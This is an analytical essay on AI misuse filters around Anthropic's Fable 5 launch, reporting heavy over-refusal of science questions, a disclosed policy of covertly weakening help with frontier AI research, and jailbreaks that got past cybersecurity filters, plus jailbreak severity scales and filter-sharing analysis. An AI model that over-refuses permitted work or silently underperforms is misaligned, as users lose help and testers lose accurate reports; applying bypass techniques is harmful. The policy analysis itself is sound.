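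Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable answers, gives a rough measure of how much the filter hurt Anthropic against a competitor. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, often because the filter misclassified science questions as dangerous. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, it passed 22.8%, close to the 23.8% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With the fallback tasks included, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. The gap grew from one point to two, a small change but an unfavorable one for Anthropic, whose model is more expensive and supposedly stronger.

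Testers also had a problem with data retention, separate from the filters' strictness. Anthropic required every customer to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days to detect complex attacks and study jailbreaks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its private questions under that condition. Companies with confidential data had the same reason to avoid the model, so a count of departing customers wouldn't show how many left because of the filters.

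The public record of the launch consists mainly of complaints. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, found that the model beat basically every other public model he had used by a considerable margin. A model that is clearly better at most tasks can annoy its users a good deal before they leave, but these reactions don't show whether anyone left.

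### The limits that users could not see

The loudest protest in the first days concerned a restriction that affected very few people. Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety, that the model would deliberately give weaker help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, with no notice to the user and no fallback. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) followed the dispute. An earlier post by Willison quoted the relevant passage, under which Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal calculations or apply light additional training. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

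Anthropic had a technical reason for hiding the limits. If users can see when a filter is triggered, they can probe it until they find a way around it. A visible filter therefore has to be robust, and making it robust takes time and usually causes more false positives. A hidden filter can be narrower. The hidden limits would have affected about 300 requests in a million.

Critics objected more to the concealment than to the number. As with the vague partial answers that Zheng and colleagues tested, users would not know to look elsewhere and might waste days on a bad answer. Hidden limits would also distort outside testing, because a tester who counts refusals would record a silently weakened answer as full compliance.

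A day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests do. It warned that users might see more false positives as a result. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category.

That objection matters for any common standard. The filter restricts Anthropic's competitors, among others, and Anthropic's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that the policy lent support to people who see AI safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research. Anthropic did have a safety argument, since a rival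 that catches up quickly may release a dangerous model without safeguards. But here competition gave the company a reason to be stricter, which is the reverse of a race to the bottom and not obviously better for the public. If competitors agreed on a shared list of forbidden subjects, outsiders would need to check that the list protected third parties rather than the companies that wrote it.

### The export controls

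On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive*, published that day, Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no details of the concern behind the order, but that the concern probably involved a jailbreak.

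The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its filters, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic then tested other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could produce the one demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model, so attackers could already run it without a filter. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only the safety margin, where the filter blocks routine defensive work as a precaution.

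If the comparison is right, the report revealed almost no marginal risk, and taking Fable 5 off the market did not protect anyone from those particular results. However, Anthropic made the comparison itself and had a strong interest in this result. The comparison also covers only what the Amazon researchers got out of the model. A government might reasonably worry that a technique that gets slightly past the filter today could get further next month, giving access to a model far better at hacking than Kimi. Anthropic answers that the technique exposed none of the model's unusual abilities and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's argument seems stronger on the public evidence, though the government published little of its own.

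Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 after a 19-day absence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the preceding weeks had been spent working with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

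By Anthropic's own account, the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging in order to block results that programmers or attackers could get from a smaller model. The main benefit was that Fable 5 could go back on sale. Anthropic reports that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the safeguards before and after the change and found both versions extraordinarily strong, so it is even harder to see what the change did for public safety.

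The export controls were a very large outside penalty of the kind the two-firm game requires, but they penalized the company that probably had the strictest filters, for results that its rivals' products would also give. Such a penalty gives companies a reason to avoid attention, and the simplest way for a competitor to do so is to invite less outside testing. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases of leading models, since every company's safeguards have narrow weaknesses. After the episode, it began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

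The order also came three months after the Defense Department had punished the company for restricting too much, by declaring Claude a supply chain risk. Now another part of the government was punishing it for restricting too little. Neither had a written rule on how strict a filter should be.

### Erosion or better precision?

On August 7, Anthropic updated the biology filter, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Users could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and schoolbook biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) treated the update as a loosening, while Anthropic called it an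 improvement.

Both descriptions can be accurate, because a lower fallback rate can come from a better filter or a looser one. Suppose the launch filter flagged 1,000 biology requests a week, including all 10 that came from people planning harm, and the new one flags 150. If the classifier has become better at recognising harmless questions, the 150 might still include all 10. If Anthropic had only raised the threshold, the 150 might include just six. Customers would see the same 85% drop in both cases, but the public would be less safe with the higher threshold.

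Anthropic's account suggests that the classifier became more precise. The company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then generated new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. This work takes much more effort than moving a threshold. Before release, Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful requests and dual-use research, but its announcement does not include the share of these that the classifier missed before or after retraining.

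Anthropic has also changed what the 85% figure describes. In August, it referred to biology-related fallbacks in general. A few weeks later, when Anthropic released the next version of the model, it applied the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August claim is more informative because, if all biology fallbacks fell by 85% and research requests remained blocked, at least 85 of every 100 fallbacks at launch were for questions that Anthropic now considers safe. The later claim covers only harmless questions, so the overall drop could be smaller.

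The next change is harder to classify as a gain in precision. At the start of September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, and *Made with Fable 5.1* promises users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Part of the reduction came from better classifiers. The rest came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities, though it is still not allowed to write exploits for them. Anthropic counts the whole reduction as a fall in false positives. But in July it had listed some vulnerability searches as high-risk dual use and intended to block them. If Fable 5.1 is now allowed to do those searches too, blocking them in July was not a false positive.

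There are two decent reasons for the new rule. Defenders usually gain more than attackers when someone finds and reports a vulnerability, and other models had become able to find many of the same vulnerabilities. Under the four categories, the second reason alone would justify moving requests into the low-risk group. The same reasoning could also loosen filters over the years, since each developer would allow what the others' models can already do, and all the models would keep improving.

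Commercial pressure played some part. Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 as an answer to customer feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that this could become the usual way to release a model, because greater intelligence is no longer enough unless the release also addresses customers' concerns. In Anthropic's own comparison on a test of business tasks, Fable 5 scored 17.1%, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 19.6% and Anthropic's Opus 5 at 26.9%, with every task that the filter interrupted counted as zero. Customers who saw these scores would have had reason to question paying more for Fable 5.

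Anthropic's promise at launch to narrow the filters as soon as it could is evidence against the erosion theory, because it came before any competitor had time to respond. Anthropic was also ahead of its rivals on most of the tests it published, whereas the competition argument predicts that companies that are behind will loosen first. The biology update in particular looks like commercial pressure producing a better classifier, a good outcome that Anthropic's second weapons filter had already shown to be possible. The September change was partly a better classifier and partly a decision to permit more.

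Better evidence would come from counting the harmful requests that get through the filter. One method is to run a fixed set of harmful requests through each version, ideally a set kept by someone other than the developer. Another is to look for misuse after the fact. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude briefly assesses, after each of its answers, whether the conversation involves a harmful request. On Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the most serious ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest.

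That error rate is acceptable because a flag only prompts a closer look, as with the first-stage probe in Anthropic's weapons filter. Since June, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, so the filters let a significant amount through even in the months when users found them too strict. Anthropic can also use the method to estimate the rate of missed misuse before and after each change to the filters. A rise after August 7 or after the September release would suggest that the change had weakened the filters, while a steady rate would suggest that it had made them more precise. The estimate would still leave out any misuse that both the self-assessment and the stronger classifier miss.

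### Checking the user as well as the request

A better classifier can't settle every case, because sometimes only information from outside the conversation can separate a legitimate request from a harmful one. Suppose 100 people send Fable 5 the same request for an exploit, and 99 of them test networks for a living while one is a criminal. A filter that reads only the text has to block all 100 or none. If Anthropic can check identities and approves 80 of the professionals in advance, it can answer those 80 requests and block the other 20, including the criminal's.

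Anthropic has built two programmes on this principle. The Cyber Verification Program gives security teams models with fewer cybersecurity restrictions. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, does the same for biology while leaving all other safeguards in place. It enrolled its first participants around the release of Fable 5.1. Approved researchers get Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with safeguards designed for professional research.

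A common standard could use such programmes instead of setting one strictness for everybody. Anthropic could keep a very strict filter for the public because the people with the best reasons to object to it had another way to get access. This relieves much of the commercial pressure to loosen the filter.

The drawback is that the company now decides who counts as legitimate. A large drug company can easily prove what it does, but a student, an independent security researcher or a small laboratory abroad may not be able to. When Mythos 5.1 was released, only US organisations could use it, although Anthropic was discussing wider access with the government. Vetting can also fail, because an approved employee may turn malicious, or a thief may steal an approved account and get a model with fewer filters. Both risks grow as more people gain access.

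Anthropic kept this approach in Fable 5.2, which it released on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards for the public version and two "recently expanded" verification programmes for everyone whose work the safeguards obstruct. Anthropic also cut the price by 20%. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can apply for less restricted versions of several models, including Mythos itself and the cheaper Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

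The filters now reduce performance very little on work outside the sensitive subjects. On a test of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its filters on, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the filters intervened.

In the sensitive subjects, each fallback may now cause a larger drop in capability. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that most applications still send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Opus 4.8 was the next best model in June, but by November Anthropic had released Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and two new versions of Fable. A programmer whose request is wrongly flagged therefore drops much further than before. A standard that measured only how often a filter fires would not capture this change.

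### How OpenAI's and Google's filters compare

Anthropic described Fable 5 as strict, but that doesn't establish how it ranked against rival products. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 blog post, made an earlier comparison of companies' safeguards in biology. By late summer 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all acknowledged that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons, and all relied on safeguards to prevent it. According to the post, OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable plan based on classifiers and decent evidence that it worked. Google DeepMind also used classifiers but disclosed almost nothing about them, and xAI mentioned filters without explaining what they were.

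Those differences concern disclosure more than strictness. OpenAI seems to have been as strict as Anthropic on plainly harmful requests, since both companies' filters blocked every prompt in Naphade and colleagues' test. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro answered some of the prompts. The test can't show which company blocked more student questions about cells, the area where Fable 5 stood out at launch.

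The Amazon report happens to allow a comparison of Anthropic's and OpenAI's cybersecurity filters. Anthropic found that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could discover the vulnerabilities without any bypass, so OpenAI's filter allowed work that Fable 5's was supposed to block. But Anthropic's Opus 4.8 could identify them too, and GPT-5.5 was less capable than Fable 5, so its looser filter may have been proportionate. To judge whether OpenAI is willing to accept more risk, we would need to see its filter on a model as capable as Fable 5 at finding vulnerabilities.

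OpenAI appears to separate its users in a similar way. Anthropic's benchmark table compares Mythos 5.2 with GPT-6 Cyber, which is listed separately from OpenAI's general model, GPT-6 Astra. The name GPT-6 Cyber suggests a version for security work, but it doesn't show who may use the model or how OpenAI vets them. The table has no equivalent entry for Google. If several companies each approve their own trusted users, someone Anthropic turns away can apply to another company, so a lax approval procedure at one could undo the others' caution, just as a loose filter would.

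## What rivals already share: a jailbreak scale, a nuclear filter and DNA order screening

Competitors can share some of the work of preventing misuse without agreeing on how strict to be. AI companies have drafted a common scale for rating jailbreaks, and Anthropic has offered other developers its method for detecting conversations about nuclear weapons. The largest companies that make DNA to order have gone further. Since 2009, they have screened their customers' orders under a voluntary common protocol.

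### A scale for rating jailbreaks

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June was hard to settle partly because Anthropic and the US government had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for this purpose, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among its co-developers, along with other partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations Anthropic's strongest models for defensive work. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that the scale imitates the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

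Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | How the score works |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | The top score of 4 is for expert-level output with severe consequences; unreliable output scores lower |
| Breadth | On how many different attack tasks does it work? | 0 if it works on only one vulnerability |
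| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | Higher if the model does more of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | Full score if it is public; 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Capability gain is about skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization is about skill at using AI models. A jailbreak that takes great patience to reproduce but gets the model to write expert attack code scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

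The four scores add up to an overall level, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

Adding scores can understate how serious a jailbreak is. A jailbreak that produces an expert-level attack on a single vulnerability, but is secret and very hard to use, could get 4 for capability gain and 0 for everything else. A well-known, easy trick that helps slightly with many tasks could reach the same total. Anthropic therefore lets assessors use their judgement to raise the final level above the calculated one, for example if the jailbreak uncovers an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to fix it.

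Judgement can never lower the calculated level. This is a good rule, because a company has an obvious interest in playing down a jailbreak of its own model and could otherwise explain away a high score. But the company can still influence the scores on the axes, which are judgements too. Capability gain leaves the most room for this. A score of zero there ends the calculation at CJS-0, however broad, easy and public the jailbreak is.

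#### How a permissive rival lowers the score

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging program that a vast number of other programs include. The flaw became public in December 2021. In Anthropic's example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw. If this happens in December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool can find the flaw, the jailbreak is severe. If the model does the same thing today, the score is zero, because Log4Shell is famous and every scanner detects it, so the attacker gains nothing.

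That is the right answer for Log4Shell, because the scanners that made the jailbreak worthless to attackers also let defenders find and fix the flaw on their own servers. But Anthropic measures gain against everything attackers can already use. That includes "comparable publicly deployed resources", and a competitor's AI model would presumably count as one.

Suppose five providers block a dangerous hacking task and a sixth starts to allow it. A jailbreak that unlocks the task on one of the five now gives attackers little that they couldn't get from the sixth, so its score falls, possibly to zero. The same jailbreak would also score lower on any of the other four. Unlike with Log4Shell, the score falls without anyone becoming better protected.

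The lower score is accurate, because that jailbreak adds little to the danger. But if companies or governments use the scale to decide how strong safeguards must be, one permissive provider would lower the standard expected of all the others. The same marginal-risk reasoning could let safeguards gradually weaken under the companies' own policies.

It isn't clear how many permissive providers this would take. Anthropic's rule for vulnerability searches on Fable 5 covers vulnerabilities that no other model can find and those that many can, but not those that only a few can.

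A jailbreak scale could solve this problem the way CVSS does. CVSS gives each software flaw a base score that doesn't change over time, and it uses separate measures for changing circumstances, such as whether attackers have begun to exploit the flaw. A jailbreak scale could likewise use one number for how dangerous the unlocked help is and another for how much it adds to what is available elsewhere. A high first number and a low second one would direct attention to the rival that already provides the help.

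0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a competing system that rates a jailbreak as more severe the more models and vendors it affects. None of Anthropic's four axes measures how many products a jailbreak affects. That omission would matter a great deal if several companies used the same filter, since one technique might then work on all their products.

### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

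Anthropic's draft doesn't name anyone to settle disagreements about a score. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had proposed an alternative on June 26, while Fable 5 was still off the market. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) also uses four axes, but they only partly match Anthropic's.

| CNAS axis | What it measures | Closest axis in Anthropic's draft |
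|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one subject, or across several subjects | Breadth, though only within cybersecurity |
| Depth | Whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or extended autonomous work | None |
| Unlocks | How dangerous the content is, with low severity for what is already available | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | How many people can get or reproduce the technique | Discoverability, and partly ease of weaponization |

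A depth axis is a useful addition to a jailbreak scale. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute took hours to develop a jailbreak of Fable 5 that worked for single exchanges, and within days had extended it to longer tasks that the model carries out as an agent. The second version was considerably more worrying because a modern cyberattack takes many steps, and a depth axis would show that difference.

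The "unlocks" axis has the same weakness as Anthropic's capability gain, because anything attackers can already get receives a low rating. But CNAS wants the government to do the rating. Two agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency (NSA), would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, judge its severity and decide what to make public. They would therefore discover a permissive competitor while rating the jailbreak. The response would scale with the rating, from a simple patch to identity checks to cutting off public access.

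The government may not be neutral either. The NSA mainly does foreign intelligence, which can benefit from unrepaired software flaws. It is also part of the Defense Department, which had declared Claude a supply chain risk three months earlier. Companies could reasonably fear that an unrelated dispute would affect the rating.

Still, leaving the decision to the companies has worked badly. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several leading developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he reports that the developers listen to his organisation's findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee to act at all. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered outsiders any concrete way to report a jailbreak. If even well-connected testers can't get a severity rating accepted, agreeing on who sets the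 rating is probably more urgent than agreeing on the axes.

The scale has since moved closer to being an industry project. On November 10, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. The system grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to three of Anthropic's four axes, so the system is probably a development of the July draft. It is still a proposal and doesn't oblige any company to publish a score or any government to respect one.

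The Forum already has a use for a common scale. Its member companies agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes. A company that receives a warning from a competitor needs to know how urgently to act. Rivals can agree on how urgent a warning is and still set their filters very differently.

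### A nuclear filter that others could copy

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It built the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. A private company would struggle to build one alone, because much of what makes a nuclear question dangerous is secret.

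NNSA staff first spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level they could share with Anthropic, which turned the list into a classifier. Neither side could test it on real examples, because the agency had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users. Anthropic therefore generated artificial test prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). The agency checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

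Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful test cases, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all cases correctly. All the errors were missed harmful cases, which made up 5.2% of the harmful cases and 3.8% of the whole test. About 73% of the test cases must therefore have been harmful, which is quite unlike real use.

That leaves only about 80 harmless cases in a test of 300. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have a 45% chance of getting 80 right in a row, so a perfect result can't rule out that error rate. At that rate, the classifier would cause 100 false alarms in 10,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics, quite possibly more than the number of real threats.

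Anthropic did find false alarms once it ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. The classifier seems to work well as an alarm that prompts a second check, and Anthropic described it as an experimental addition to its monitoring. If a company used it alone to block answers, the false alarms would matter much more.

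Anthropic planned to share its method, rather than a finished product for everyone to run, through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the agency. Anthropic is the only company publicly known to use the classifier. Five months after the offer, the Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) still described substantial uncertainty about which further measures were needed and which industry should take them. It mentioned classifiers as one option, along with removing information from models and limiting what nuclear facilities make public.

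This slow uptake is informative because the commercial obstacles are small. Hardly any paying customer wants help with a nuclear weapon, so a provider would gain almost nothing by being looser than its rivals. Some companies may already have had their own filters. xAI's classifiers, for instance, cover nuclear weapons. Others may have doubted that the danger justified the effort.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise "security theater" because a model that never had access to nuclear secrets can't reveal them, with or without a classifier. Her objection is strong against the idea that the filter guards secrets, but weaker against filtering in general, since a model can also help someone build a weapon by combining and explaining public information.

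Nuclear security experts at the Forum's workshops considered the worst outcomes to be the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of a nuclear facility, and saw access to material, rather than knowledge, as the main obstacle for an attacker. Someone planning a theft or sabotage would need to know about buildings, guards and computer systems, and a classifier trained on signs of weapons development could easily miss such questions. The workshops excluded weapons design because it involves classified information, so they don't show that the filter is useless. But if every developer copied it, they might all overlook the same threats.

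The NNSA partnership also depended on politics. Salem reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that in early 2026, after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with the company. A shared filter that needs secret government knowledge to stay current would be safer if it didn't depend on the government's relationship with one company.

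### DNA orders under a common protocol

Biologists who need a particular gene often send its sequence to a company that makes and ships the DNA. Some sequences come from dangerous viruses or bacteria, and a skilled person could try to rebuild a pathogen from them. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts how a *Guardian* reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA to a London flat in 2006.

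Three years later, the five largest suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen every order. *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (European Biotechnology Science and Industry News, 2009) put their combined market share at 80%. The consortium's protocol covers both the sequence and the customer. Members compare the complete sequence of each order with a pathogen database the consortium developed and with at least one of the large international sequence databases, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*.

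The two-firm game helps explain why competitors agreed to this. Suppliers had little reason to loosen their screening, since orders for dangerous sequences bring in very little money, and an attack with purchased DNA could lead investigators to the supplier and ruin the whole industry's reputation. Agreement was also fairly easy because a few companies held most of the market.

#### Coverage, cost and non-members

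By 2022, the consortium had grown from five members to 23, but IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* puts its share of the industry at roughly 80%, the same as at the start. If the two estimates are comparable, suppliers outside the consortium have together grown about as fast as the consortium itself. Some of these suppliers may also screen orders, but they have not promised to.

A malicious customer can look for a DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders, just as an attacker can look for the AI provider with the loosest filter, so screening 80% of the market prevents less than 80% of the harm.

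Non-members can also save money by skipping reviews. Companies that screen orders have to pay for the software and for someone who knows biology to review the orders it flags. Suppose each review costs $50 and the software flags one order in 50. Reviews then add an average of $1 per order, which is 1% of a $100 order but 10% of a $10 order. As DNA gets cheaper, a supplier that skips the reviews gains a larger price advantage, and it can also deliver sooner. A voluntary agreement that was cheap to keep at first can therefore become harder to keep even if its rules stay the same.

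Screening remains voluntary in the United States, as AEI's *Competitive Compliance* noted in February 2026. According to its subtitle, uniform standards "support innovation and thwart regulatory capture", whereas Kireyev and Vitorino found that uniform rules could help the largest AI companies. Both can be right, because the two markets differ. In Kireyev and Vitorino's AI market, weaker models win customers by answering questions that stronger ones refuse. A DNA supplier that doesn't screen mainly avoids a cost that its careful competitors pay, and a uniform rule would end that advantage. The rule could still favour large suppliers if small ones couldn't afford to comply, which is a good reason to share screening software.

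#### Audits and government purchasing

New members have to demonstrate that they can screen, but EBRC found that the consortium did not require any retest afterwards, so a company could pass once and then let its screening deteriorate. Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus in a test. The suppliers did not ship a complete virus, and some of those tested did not belong to the consortium. But the result suggests that poor screening can persist for years despite a written protocol if nobody tests it.

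The US government tried to use its spending to get non-members to screen orders. Under a 2024 White House framework, researchers with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that declared they screened their orders. A supplier could still refuse to screen, but would lose many of its academic customers. In May 2025, around the time the requirement was due to start, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. There is therefore almost no evidence of whether the original rule would have worked, but the order shows how quickly a new administration can change a purchasing rule. A similar rule for AI could require agencies to buy only models with tested safeguards. It would mainly influence companies that want government contracts.

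#### Where the comparison with AI fails

A DNA supplier can use software to compare an ordered sequence with the known sequences of dangerous organisms. AI providers have no such list of dangerous requests, and a student and an attacker can send the same words. The difference is one of degree, because people also disagree about which sequences are dangerous.

DNA suppliers also have more time to review requests. A customer who waits days for a delivery may not notice an hour's delay while an expert checks the order, whereas someone using a chatbot expects an answer in seconds. The supplier also knows the customer's address and usually their institution. When its software flags a legitimate order, the supplier can ask about the customer's work and then send the DNA, so a false positive often delays an order instead of blocking it. Anthropic tries to provide something similar through its verification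 programmes, but most people who use AI models have never had to prove who they are.

DNA buyers and AI users also have different alternatives to a supplier that screens. A laboratory can buy a machine that makes short pieces of DNA, and an AI user can turn to an open-weight model. But a manufacturer has to build and ship each machine and can check who is buying it, while anyone can copy an open-weight model at almost no cost. A common protocol is therefore likely to cover less of the AI market than of the DNA market, at least for dangers that open models are capable enough to pose.

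The DNA industry's approach to testing would suit AI companies better than its protocol. A consortium working group asked four developers of screening tools to screen the same sequences from three groups of controlled organisms. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes the aim as a baseline of accuracy for comparing different approaches. The group found accuracy hard to assess because definitions of risk are ambiguous. AI companies would have the same difficulty, but they too could use different filters and measure them with one test.

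### One shared filter or several

Besides saving money, a shared filter could keep companies from winning customers by refusing fewer requests, if they all ran it at the same threshold. This benefit comes from the agreed threshold, so different filters that all had to pass the same demanding test would provide much of it.

The usual objection is that identical filters fail together. Nuclear security instead relies on defence in depth, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as several independent layers around one target, with no single point of failure. Developers apply this principle within their own products. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) reports that they typically combine several measures and evaluate them both separately and together.

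An attacker has to get past every layer of one product, but needs only one of several competing products to answer. Suppose each filter misses 5% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. The table compares identical filters with filters whose errors are completely independent.

| | Identical filters | Independent filters |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request gets past two filters on the same product | 5% | 0.25% |
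| Harmful request gets past at least one of ten products, with one filter each | 5% | 40% |
| Harmless request is blocked by all ten products | 1% | Almost never |

Variety among filters helps the defender within one product, but across ten products it helps an attacker who tries them all, because each additional filter has different gaps. Identical filters miss the same attacks, but they also block the same ones, so the claim that they are dangerous because they fail together is only half right. For honest users, however, variety between products is clearly better, as the last row shows.

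The calculation makes the shared filter look better than it is, for two reasons. It covers only one request, but attackers can keep trying, and they could look for a bypass on the product with the weakest monitoring and then use it on the most capable model. It also assumes that errors are scattered across subjects. If the designers of the shared filter overlook a whole subject, as a nuclear filter might overlook sabotage, every product will answer questions about it. If separate teams designed the filters, at least one would be more likely to notice the gap.

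One repair to a shared filter protects every product, but the 2025 agreement to share information about jailbreaks already provides some of that benefit.

Developers often train their filters on similar examples, so the filters will have some weaknesses in common. But their strength varies widely, as FAR.AI found when it compared four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). At present, an attacker therefore gains more from the weakest product than from any weakness that all the products share. FAR.AI also proposed a shared minimum made up of defences that competitors already use.

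A combination seems better than either extreme. Each company could run a shared filter for a few extreme dangers and also keep its own. Suppose the shared filter misses 5% of harmful requests and each company's own filter misses 20%, again with independent errors. Only 1% of harmful requests to any one product would then get past both filters. Someone who tried the same request on all ten products would succeed 4.5% of the time, compared with 89% if the companies had only their own filters. Switching products would help an attacker less because the shared filter blocks the same requests on all of them, and each company's own filter would still catch some of the requests it misses.

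The shared layer would have to be narrow, because users whose harmless requests it blocked could not turn to another provider. A filter that blocks detailed help with building weapons might be narrow enough, but Fable 5's first biology filter would not have been, because it blocked almost everything a biologist might ask.

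## The 2026 plans for an industry standards body, and the antitrust objection

Even a narrow shared filter needs someone to write its rules, test whether each company applies them and act when one doesn't. In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all came to support a new organisation that would set standards for the most capable models. They first wanted the federal government to supervise it, but by September they were planning to run it themselves. Such an organisation could impose the outside penalty needed in the two-firm game, but it could also give the largest companies a legitimate-seeming way to agree to compete less.

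### The brokers' regulator as a model

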